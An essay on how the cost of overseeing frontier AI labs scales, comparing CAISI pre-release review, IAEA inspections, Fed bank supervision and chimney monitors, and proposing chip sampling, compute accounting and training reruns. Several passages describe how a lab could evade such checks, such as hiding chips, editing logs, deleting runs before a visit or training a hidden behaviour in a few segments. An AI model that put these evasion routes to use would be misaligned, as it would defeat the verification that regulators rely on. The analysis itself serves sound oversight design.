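Boeing's employees worked for the company whose products they checked. An outside auditor is more independent, but still depends on the firm for its fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested how much this dependence matters. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state that already required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

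The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

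Under the old system, the auditors hardly checked anything. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

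The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid and how much from the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements probably mattered, because an auditor who falsifies ten reports, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, has only an 11% chance of escaping every recheck. A regulator that can recognise a wrong answer can therefore make a large private workforce much more honest by repeating a small part of its work.

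Measuring soot is easier than judging a frontier model, because two engineers with the same equipment should get nearly the same reading from a chimney if both are competent. Competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so an auditor could defend a lenient verdict as an honest difference of opinion. Randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally would still be easy to copy, and neither requires the government to hire many experts.

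### A deadline for CAISI

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed compulsory review of the most capable AI models in the United States. CAISI would evaluate them before their public release, once it had enough technical expertise and capacity. It could recommend changes but not block a release. Much would depend on CAISI's budget, because the developer could release the model "without penalty" if CAISI didn't finish within a period set by law, whether for lack of staff, hardware or anything else.

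Khan (2026), in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the gate would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI kept up, every lab would have to wait for CAISI's findings, publish them and explain its own response. If CAISI fell behind, the obligation to wait would disappear when there was most to review.

The number of models that arrive together matters more than the yearly total. Suppose CAISI has four teams, a review takes one team six weeks, and the deadline is also six weeks. The teams can review about 34 models a year, which is enough for five labs that each submit six. But if six models arrive in the same week, two of them go on sale without a finished review. To prevent this, CAISI would need six teams, which would be busy less than 60% of the time over the year. A legislature that looks only at the average workload would consider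 CAISI overstaffed.

The rule also gives labs a reason to keep CAISI busy. A lab could submit its model when its competitors do, or answer questions slowly. OpenAI's plan would at least limit the number of submissions by setting thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

American drug regulation once had a similar rule. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She also found reports of nerve damage in a British medical journal that Merrell hadn't mentioned to her. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval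 later that year.

Kelsey did this without a large staff, but she could stop the review clock if information was missing. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention such a power. With it, CAISI could at least put the burden of missing information on the lab that left it out. Kelsey could also keep the drug off the market, whereas CAISI could only delay a model.

Deadlines can weaken a review even when missing one doesn't trigger automatic approval. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before its modern target dates, and that those drugs were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the result fits the patent examiners' behaviour.

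Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to meet its deadlines or changing what happens when it misses one, for example by giving it a limited extension. An extension costs almost nothing but delays the lab. More funding avoids that delay if CAISI can find people to hire. Khan expects experts to be scarcer than computing power, because testing a model means running it, which takes far less computing than training it.

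Testing a model would cost little by the labs' standards. AISI tested about 11 models a year between its founding in November 2023 and July 2026. Even if it had spent its whole 2025/26 budget on testing, each model would have cost £6 million to test, about as much as Anthropic spent every hour in the third quarter of 2026. The real figure must be much lower, since AISI also does a lot of research.

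However, even a well-funded reviewer can't yet run a complete test. Khan points out that two of the dangers in OpenAI's plan, loss of control over AI and AI that speeds up its own development, have no accepted measure. CAISI would have to work out the methods with the labs whose models it tests, and those labs could influence what the tests leave out.

OpenAI would also have large developers hire independent auditors every year. Khan notes the conflict of interest in letting firms pay for their own audits and asks why the government shouldn't do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. By comparison, the FAA had 79 organisations to oversee and the Gujarat regulator had hundreds of factories. With so few labs, the main reason to delegate would be that the experts won't work for the government.

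Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares the plan to the FAA's system. If the law also required the government's approval before release, a shortage of reviewers would tend to delay models instead of letting them through.

Neither plan is law. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Outsiders can't estimate how many submissions CAISI will have to review without knowing which models the framework covers.

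## Whether on-site inspection follows the number of sites or the money spent in them

Unlike reviewers, who have submissions sent to them, inspectors have to travel, so the cost of inspection seems likely to depend mainly on how many places they must visit. The IAEA has the longest international record on which to test this. It reports that in 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,150 verifications in the field, at over 1,380 nuclear facilities and other locations.

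*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or about €54,000 for each field verification if there are as many as in 2024. Only 40% of the money goes to the three divisions that carry out safeguards in particular countries. The rest pays for instruments, laboratories, information analysis, computing and management. A core group of over 275 inspectors does most of the travelling. The IAEA counts more than 14,000 days in the field a year, or about 50 per inspector.

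The nuclear verification budget is around 0.05% of nuclear energy sales. Baker puts those sales at 0.4% of gross world product, which would be more than $400 billion a year.

### Five years of nuclear inspections

If inspection followed the amount of activity inside the sites, the IAEA's visits should have risen with the nuclear material it oversees. The agency counts this material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, for example). Its figures for 2018 and 2023 allow a comparison:

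| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities of material | 212,814 | 235,939 | +10.9% |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 | +4.0% |
| Field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 | +4.2% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | +5.1% |
| Regular safeguards budget | €138.6m | €162m | +17% |

Verifications rose at almost exactly the same rate as the number of sites, and less than half as fast as the amount of material. The budget rose slightly less than euro-area prices, so it was about flat in real terms.

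These changes are too small to prove much. Verifications rose by 6% between 2017 and 2018, from 2,843 to 3,011, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They rose by less over the next five years. A flat budget also limits how many trips the agency can make, so the figures may reflect what it could afford rather than what it needed. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports a growing workload and strained budgets. Member states froze the agency's 2026 budget in cash terms, although the original proposal would have covered inflation.

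More nuclear material need not mean more visits, because much of the increase is spent fuel, which piles up at power stations that inspectors already visit. They can measure a container once, seal it, and afterwards check only the seal.

Inspection effort depends more on the activity inside a site when the material is hard to count. A reactor's fuel comes in numbered assemblies, but a fuel factory may hold tonnes of powder, pellets and scrap. Checking the whole inventory of a large facility can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites. The average field verification in 2023 took four and a half days.

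How an industry expands therefore affects its inspectors' workload as much as how fast it expands. Adding a large reactor to an existing power station creates little extra travel for IAEA inspectors, but building the same capacity as ten small reactors in ten towns gives them ten new places to visit. The agency lists small modular reactors among its priorities for new inspection methods.

### How many items inspectors have to check

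Inspectors rarely check everything at a site. They compare a random sample of items with the operator's records. Suppose a store holds N items, the operator has falsified d of them, and inspectors check n. Each falsified item has a probability of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the probability that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a probability β of missing them all, they set the two equal and solve for n:

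n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

This slightly overstates the work, because once one falsified item has escaped, the others are a little more likely to be in the sample. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing every falsified item, they need the following numbers of checks:

| Items in the store (N) | Falsified items (d) | Checks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 582 |
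| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |

When a store is ten times as large, an inspector needs only one more check if the operator falsifies the same share of the items, but ten times as many checks if the operator falsifies the same number. As long as the falsified share is small, the number of checks needed is about 3N/d, where N is the number of items in the store and d is the number falsified, so doubling both leaves the number of checks about the same.

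Whether a small sample is enough therefore depends on what counts as a violation. A factory that skips one safety test in twenty is cheating on a fixed share of its output, and 60 checks will probably expose it however much it produces. But 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb whether the store holds 80 kg or 80 tonnes, so without seals, checks would have to grow in proportion to the stock. If a store doubles and the old half stays under seal, inspectors have to check the seals but measure no more than before.

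The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a falsified item. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need 117 checks in the first row instead of 59. Better instruments or training can therefore save as much work as a smaller store would.

Inspection has two cost drivers, then:

C = F + a·V + b·n

The annual cost of inspection depends on the number of visits, the cost of each visit, the number of items checked and the cost of checking each item. Extra spending inside existing sites raises the cost of inspection only if it adds items to check or makes the checks harder.

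### Two experiments with random inspections

Finding violations is not much use unless firms then behave better. Levine, Toffel and Johnson tested whether they do in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency had picked some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

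Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. A single visit apparently made workplaces safer for several years. The study found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

More inspections had much less effect in Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had tested new rules for pollution auditors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes an experiment with the government's own inspectors at 960 factories. The researchers chose about half of the factories at random, and the regulator inspected those roughly twice as often as the rest. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random instead of sending inspectors where it thought best.

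The factories that received twice as many inspections complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual visits, and the regulator kept its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it concentrated heavily on those it suspected. In the researchers' model, half the factories got less than one visit a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten. The model implies that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

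California's inspections were also random, but they worked. The agency drew workplaces from dangerous industries, which is already a form of targeting. Many California workplaces had also gone years without a visit, so an inspector could tell a manager about hazards that nobody had noticed. The Gujarat regulator already visited many factories regularly, and their managers presumably knew that the factories were polluting. If they also knew that the regulator rarely punished ordinary violations, one more visit gave them little reason to change. In Becker's inequality, the extra inspections raised the chance of detection without raising the expected penalty much.

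### Choosing where to go

Good targeting can save inspectors many visits. Suppose 10 of 100 sites are breaking the rules and inspectors can make 20 visits. If they choose sites at random, they will reach two violators on average. If tips and past records make them five times as likely to pick a violator as an honest site, they will reach about seven. They would need about 70 random visits to reach that many.

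The IAEA targets its inspections by working out how each country might obtain material for a bomb. According to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff list the possible routes, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or enriching uranium in a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. Routes that a country could complete within two years, or that involve the most sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive checks.

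By mid-2025, the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries. The expected number of annual field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few. Because the department had to stay within its existing resources, these results aren't independent evidence that the old number of visits was enough. They do show that the agency could move its effort towards the more dangerous routes without a larger budget.

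A weakness of targeting is that violators can learn what attracts inspectors. If inspectors always go to the largest sites, a violator will use a small one. Some visits should therefore be random, even though random visits find fewer violations on average. The IAEA wants better randomisation as well as better analysis. Its visit counts leave out the places it can't enter. The EU (2026) noted that, for 2025, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about declared material at several Iranian facilities.

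### Baker's estimate for AI data centres

In 2023, Baker asked whether inspecting AI data centres would cost more than inspecting nuclear plants. Inspectors would confirm that the chips in a data centre match a declared list and that nobody has tampered with them. They would pick serial numbers at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips.

An operator might hide undeclared chips among the declared ones, in a storeroom or in a secret room. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the other areas and compare the building with its plans. They would also watch the exits, in case someone moved chips from a room they hadn't searched to one they had. An operator who couldn't produce a chip might say that it had just left the building, so Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them.

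Baker found estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and presumably far fewer held advanced AI chips. The IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year, so an AI inspectorate making as many could have visited each site several times a year. Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or "roughly similar", meaning less than ten times as large, but warned that these were very rough calculations and not robust predictions.

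Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would need to check using a formula similar to the one above. He assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detecting it. The report used a total of 2.5 billion chips, which was deliberately far too high. This gave 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By comparison, Baker's rough figure for the IAEA was 140,000 items in physical inventories, plus 25,000 seals.

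Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022. It found that this total was more than tripling each year, which would bring it to around 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

AI sites are harder to count because no treaty requires anyone to declare them. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, counted 1,136 large data centres belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024, and expected 130 to 140 more each year. That suggests about 1,400 today, but many mainly do ordinary cloud computing. If AI sites held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s each on average, there would be about 500 of them. The true number of large AI data centres could easily be below 500 or above 1,400, depending on what counts as large.

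The size of a violation can come from the training threshold in California's SB 53. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second takes about 7,900 years to do 10^26 operations, so a secret training run of that size would occupy 7,900 such chips for a year. With these inputs, Baker's estimate becomes:

| | Baker, 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 100–1,000 | about 500–1,400 |
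| AI chips in the world | 2.5 billion (deliberately high) | about 50 million H100 equivalents |
| Chips needed for a year to commit a violation | 10,000–100,000 | about 7,900 H100 equivalents |
| Checks a year for 90% detection | 58,000–580,000 | about 14,500 |

Each newer chip has the computing power of several H100s, but this hardly changes the number of checks, because the number of chips in the stock and the number needed for a violation fall in the same proportion. The 14,500 checks are fewer than the 26,000 seals the IAEA verified in 2023.

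If inspectors visited each AI site as often as the IAEA visits its sites, about 2.3 times a year, they would make between 1,150 and 3,200 visits a year. At the IAEA's average cost per visit, these would cost roughly €63 million to €175 million. AI inspectors would probably cost more than nuclear ones because the labs also want to hire them. But even twice the upper figure would be less than 0.1% of what the largest technology firms expect to invest in 2026, so Baker's conclusion still holds.

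The number of sites may also grow far more slowly than spending. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At the lower price, the $828 billion of capital spending that the largest technology firms expect this year would buy only about 16 such centres, which an inspector could visit in a few extra trips.

Chip factories are also few. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, four of the main manufacturers, each report fewer than 20 modern plants. Inspectors could count chips as they leave those plants and build a list that other inspectors use to check the data centres. Without such a list, sampling would confirm only that declared chips are where they should be, and would miss any undeclared data centre.

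### When the checks multiply

The 14,500 checks are cheap now, but the number needed will grow with the world's stock of chips, because the violation in this estimate has a fixed size, like the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If the stock is 3.3 times as large next year, inspectors will need about 48,000 checks.

Better algorithms further increase the number of checks needed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a dangerous training run will need about 2,600 chips next year instead of 7,900. Together, the two trends multiply the checks by ten each year, to about 145,000 at the end of 2027 and 1.4 million a year later. On those assumptions, the work would grow faster than the industry's spending.

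Baker argued that growth in the stock of chips wouldn't be a problem, because an economy that could afford billions of them would be rich enough to inspect them. The world may be able to afford those inspections, but that doesn't help an inspectorate whose budget stays flat. Baker also takes the size of a violation as given.

An agreement that covers only training runs near the frontier, however, may not need more checks over time, because those runs tend to grow with the stock of chips. If the largest runs always use about the same share of the world's chips, a few thousand checks will remain enough, just as 60 checks are enough for both of the stores where the operator falsifies one item in twenty. Inspectors could keep up with a rule about the most powerful models but might fall far behind on a rule about any model above a fixed level of danger.

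The length of a violation matters too. Instead of using 7,900 chips for a year, a lab could use 95,000 for a month, and an inspector who came once a year would probably miss it. Monthly inspections would each need only a twelfth as many checks, so the yearly total would stay the same. But visiting all 500 sites every month would take 6,000 trips a year, nearly twice as many as the IAEA makes. Chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their use would make most of those trips unnecessary.

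Inspections also take up the labs' computing time. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 14,500 checks would cost the industry about $70 million a year in lost computing. That is a small burden for the industry, but a lab in the middle of a training run may still object strongly to an unannounced visit.

### What a visit can show about software

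An inspector in a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and see how much power the building can draw. They can also examine how the lab protects its models against theft, for example by asking who can copy a model and then trying to copy one without permission. Employees may tell an inspector things that never appear in a submission.

It is much harder to tell what the chips have been used for, because a chip training a forbidden model looks exactly like one training a permitted model. Enriched uranium leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can find years later, but software need not leave any such trace. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. With 24 hours' notice, a lab could stop a training run, copy the model and delete everything else.

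Repeating part of a training run is a better test than reading the lab's logs, because the lab controls the logs and may have edited them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on which Baker draws, proposes that the lab save copies of a model at intervals during training and that inspectors repeat some of the steps between copies to see whether they get the same result.

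The sampling formula also applies here. Suppose a lab divides a training run into 10,000 segments and has lied about the data or code in 500 of them. Inspectors who rerun 60 segments have a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, and they use 0.6% of the computing that the original run took. For a run that cost $1 billion, that is $6 million. But if the lab needed only ten segments to train in a hidden behaviour, inspectors would have to rerun about 2,600 for the same chance of catching one, at a cost of $260 million. The cost of inspection follows the money spent inside the site because each check repeats part of the lab's work.

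Rerunning a lab's training code also has practical difficulties. Two runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a lab might hide something within that allowance. Inspectors also need access to code and data that the lab regards as its most valuable secrets. Baker considers methods that protect those secrets one of the main things to develop before any treaty. Even a perfect rerun shows only how the lab trained the model it declared, and would not reveal a model it trained somewhere else.

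Checking which model a lab is running is cheaper. An inspector can compute a short fingerprint of the model's file and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that a reviewer tested. A match shows that the files are the same, but the lab could still have changed the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use or the filters on its answers, and it could change them again after the inspector leaves.

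## Whether continuous monitoring must grow with the activity it watches

A lab can start a new training run the day after an inspector leaves. Continuous monitoring covers the time between inspections, but more activity means more to watch, so its cost could grow as fast as the industry. The best direct measurement of whether it does comes from banking.

### Supervisors' hours at American banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the companies that own banks. Its staff work at the largest ones all year, while a small, healthy one may go two years between examinations. Supervisors report their hours on each company every week. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) uses these reports to estimate how much more work a bigger bank takes and whether the work makes banks safer.

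Their data cover about 770 companies with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014. The average company received about 1,500 hours of supervision a year, a little less than one full-time supervisor works. The researchers matched these hours to each company's accounts and its confidential rating, which runs from 1 (safest) to 5, and looked at how the company fared the following year. Their main measure of trouble was "severe stress", which they defined as a bank failing or having a rating of 4 or 5.

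Supervisors spend the most time at the banks that worry them most, so a simple comparison would make supervision look useless. The researchers therefore used three sources of variation in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own risk, which economists call instrumental variables. First, each of the Fed's twelve districts has its own staff, so a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. Second, the largest banks in a district get about 86% more hours than banks of similar size and rating that have larger banks in their district. Third, small, healthy banks need an examination only every other year, so their hours drop predictably in the year after one. The three instruments affect different sets of banks but gave broadly similar results.

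In the model, supervisors divide a fixed number of hours among banks to keep the chance of distress low. The hours needed to hold a bank's risk at a given level are proportional to A^α, where A is its assets and α is the elasticity. Eisenbach and colleagues put α at about 0.6, so a bank that is 10% larger needs about 6% more hours, and one ten times as large needs about four times as many. Ten of the smaller banks, with the same total assets as the large one, would need about two and a half times as many hours as it does.

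Yet the hours that supervisors actually worked rose almost in proportion to bank size. In the model, supervisors chose this because they gave distress at a large bank more than proportional weight, presumably since it can bring down other banks. Watching a frontier lab that has tripled in size might likewise take only about twice the work, but if an accident there would also do more harm, its overseer will want a lower risk than before, and the budget may triple anyway.

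The 0.6 figure is rough. Estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 depending on how the researchers measured distress, and only the lower two were clearly below 1. The one-for-one rise in hours is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, which the researchers described in Liberty Street Economics' *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a bank twice the size received only 62% more hours.

Supervision seemed to make banks safer. Doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank would lower its chance of severe stress in the next year by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 5.3%. For the banks with the worst ratings, the reduction was about 8 points. These figures extrapolate from smaller differences in hours, so a real doubling would probably achieve less. The same method implies that doubling hours cuts the chance of failure by one percentage point, which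 is impossible for an average bank because its chance of failure is only 0.5%.

The timing of the Fed's hiring mattered as well, because a monitor staffed for normal years will be short of people in a crisis. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half, but only gradually. Meanwhile, many banks became riskier, and large firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under its supervision for the first time. The researchers estimate that supervisory hours were more than 50% scarcer in 2009 than in 2006, and that the shortage lasted until about 2014. If the Fed had entered 2007 with its 2014 staff, bank distress during the crisis and its aftermath would have been about 10% lower, though the crisis would still have happened. The extra staff would have helped most in 2007 and 2008, when new recruits were hardest to find and train in time.

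None of this required money on the industry's scale. The Fed spent $1.6 billion on supervision and regulation in 2017, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $19 trillion in assets it oversaw. Eisenbach and colleagues calculate that spending 1% more would have avoided about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The increase would have cost $16 million, or $47 million if two other agencies that share the work did the same. The calculation applies one average effect to all banks, although the biggest banks hold most of the assets and hardly ever failed in the data. But the benefit could be much smaller than they estimate and still exceed the cost.

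### Resident inspectors, meat inspectors and share trades

Three other American arrangements watch an industry all the time. Their costs follow very different things:

| | Yearly cost | Main cost driver | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at reactors | about $1.2 million per site | Sites | Plant owners |
| Inspectors in slaughterhouses | more than $1 billion | Animals and production lines | Taxpayers, with plants paying for overtime |
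| Consolidated Audit Trail of share trading | $147 million | Orders and trades recorded | Brokers and exchanges |

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. If each works 1,900 hours a year, two inspectors cost about $1.2 million a year at the NRC's recent rate of roughly $320 an hour. The plant's owner pays, because the law makes the agency recover nearly all its budget from the industry. A plant with two large reactors might sell $700 million of electricity a year, so the inspectors would cost less than 0.2% of its sales.

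The amount of electricity a plant generates hardly affects how much inspection it requires. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the standard programme at 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year for a typical two-reactor site, down from 2,165 in 2000. Two resident inspectors work about 3,800 hours a year between them, and visiting specialists do some of the 2,012 hours. The residents spend the rest of their time on jobs such as following the plant's daily condition and writing reports.

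In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted changes that, together with cuts made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, reduce standard inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. But it kept both resident inspectors at every plant, and its staff had proposed giving them some of the specialists' work to keep them fully occupied. Most of the cost comes from keeping inspectors at the plant, so changing their list of tasks has little effect on it.

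The NRC had some good reasons for the cut. Emergency shutdowns are about half as frequent as they were in the early 2000s, and events that could have led to an accident have fallen by around 60%. The agency sensibly put less weight on the number of minor problems that inspectors find, since that number falls when they inspect less. It was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections. But the NRC was also under an executive order to reduce burdens on industry, and a good record under close inspection doesn't prove that plants would do as well with less.

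The rule requiring two resident inspectors at each site covers only today's large reactors. If it applied to ten small reactors on separate sites, they would need twenty inspectors, who would cost about $12 million a year in total. The NRC has not yet decided whether new designs need resident inspectors.

The cost of inspection rises much more closely with activity in slaughterhouses, because US law requires a government inspector to examine every carcass. The Food Safety and Inspection Service employs around 8,000 people, most of them in meat and poultry plants. Under one of the older systems for chickens, an inspector could handle at most 35 birds a minute. Since 2014, plants have been able to choose a system in which their own workers first remove defective birds, and one inspector then views up to 140 a minute, with less than half a second for each at that speed.

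This delegation cut the government's labour per bird by three quarters, but a company that opens another line still needs another inspector. In the cost formula, a fell while e stayed at 1. A regulator that makes such a saving can easily mistake it for an economy of scale. Its budget will be large enough for a few years, but will then have to grow with the industry again.

Meat inspectors have an advantage over most regulators because a plant can't legally operate without them. When automatic budget cuts threatened to send them home without pay in 2013, meat companies faced a shutdown, and Congress quickly moved $55 million to keep the inspectors at work. Under OpenAI's plan for CAISI, by contrast, models would still go through if there were too few reviewers, so the labs would have less reason to lobby for a bigger budget.

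The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders, cancellations and trades in US shares and options. It lets regulators reconstruct what happened in the market and look for manipulation. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in 2016, it expected the central database to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, more than four times as much. The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2026) attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading, which creates more data to process and store.

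According to the operator, the database received 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, a rise of 41%, while its cloud computing bill stayed at about $135 million. The cost per event fell by 30%. The operator says it found ways to process each event more cheaply. Without them, the bill would presumably have grown with the data, so the flat bill does not mean that the elasticity of cost with respect to data volume is zero.

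The database also became cheaper because it now does less. The SEC has let the operator delete some data, move other data to cheaper storage and take longer to link the records of an order. It also dropped the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and dates of birth. This should save $7 million to $9 million a year, but investigators have to look elsewhere for a customer's identity. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) comes to $147.0 million, including $77.5 million for cloud hosting.

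Brokers pay two thirds of the fees, and the exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body pay the rest. Reserves from earlier fees cover most of the 2026 budget. A fee filing with the SEC sets the brokers' rate at $0.000001 per share, or a tenth of a cent on a trade of 1,000 shares. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on who should fund the system.

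The investigators who search the database for fraud work for the SEC and the industry's regulatory bodies, which pay them from budgets separate from the $147 million.

### Monitors on Indian chimneys

Continuous monitoring may change little if the regulator doesn't act on the data. Gujarat required factories in the city of Surat to install devices that continuously measure the particulates in their chimneys and send the readings to the regulator. Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied the results with Anant Sudarshan. The monitors apparently did little to reduce pollution while the regulator kept its old methods of enforcement.

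In 2019, the researchers randomly chose about half of 317 factories, and the regulator put them into a market for pollution permits. These factories had to hold permits for all the particulates their monitors recorded, and lost money from a deposit if they fell short. The other factories also had monitors but stayed under the old rules.

The factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the old rules. They held enough permits 99% of the time, while the other factories met their limits only 66% of the time. Since both groups had the same monitoring devices, better measurement can't explain the difference. The market made penalties nearly automatic, but it also let factories that could cut pollution cheaply sell permits to those that couldn't, so the experiment doesn't show how much automatic penalties would have achieved alone.

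A monitoring system also needs a rule for missing data. Otherwise, a factory whose filters fail can hide the extra emissions by claiming that its sensor broke too. The US programme for power stations fills long gaps with high estimates of emissions, which costs the regulator almost nothing and gives the owner a reason to repair the monitor.

### Watching chips and their workloads

The closest AI equivalent of a chimney monitor would be a system that tracks what a data centre's chips are doing. Most designs for such systems have not been built. The most detailed is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes how governments that don't trust each other might check the use of thousands of chips over several months.

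The lab first declares its workloads, listing the code, data and model each one used and the chip-hours it took. The overseer then has to check whether the declared workloads really happened, and whether they account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done. If they do, the chips had no capacity left for a large secret run. Baker and colleagues call the second check compute accounting. It treats gaps much as the US power-station rules do. If the lab can't explain its missing chip-hours, the overseer assumes the worst case.

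Compute accounting needs more precision as data centres grow. A secret training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy about 7,900 H100-class chips for a year. That is 7.9% of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 such chips, so the overseer has to account for more than 92% of the capacity to rule out such a run. With a million chips, the run takes up 0.8%, and the overseer has to account for more than 99%. A lab could also split the run among several sites to make the unaccounted share at each one smaller.

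Power meters alone can't give that precision. A chip may use anything from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical capacity, and there is no simple relationship between its power draw and the useful work it does. A lab could also declare code full of unnecessary operations to hide chip-hours it had used for something else. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine the meters with checks on the code.

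Network taps, devices that read the data passing between servers, would reveal more, but the volume of data is a problem. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would need 12,500 taps, one per server, and at full speed they would produce about 100 million terabytes a day. If the taps kept a random millionth of that, the overseer would have to store about 100 terabytes a day. The sample could stay the same size as traffic grew, at least for detecting violations that take up a fixed share of the work. How to work out from such a sample exactly what program the chips ran is still unsolved.

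*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that network devices record short cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic. The lab would keep the underlying data, so most of the storage cost would fall on the lab. If the overseer later asked about a particular hour, the lab would hand over that hour's data, and the fingerprint would show whether the data had been changed. The analysis would take place in a neutral data centre that all the parties had helped to build and inspect, so that nobody could copy the lab's secrets. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, but they leave the cost of doing this at scale as an open question, and the Consolidated Audit Trail is a good reason to distrust early estimates.

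Building monitors into AI chips could give the clearest view, but many existing chips may not be secure enough. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices that operators can add to existing servers look much cheaper and might be ready sooner.

It may also be possible to limit what chips can do, which would leave less to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses slowing the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but an outside link that is fast enough to send text to users and too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and guard against changes, but wouldn't need to see the lab's code. The drawback is that the operator couldn't easily switch those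 chips from serving customers to training.

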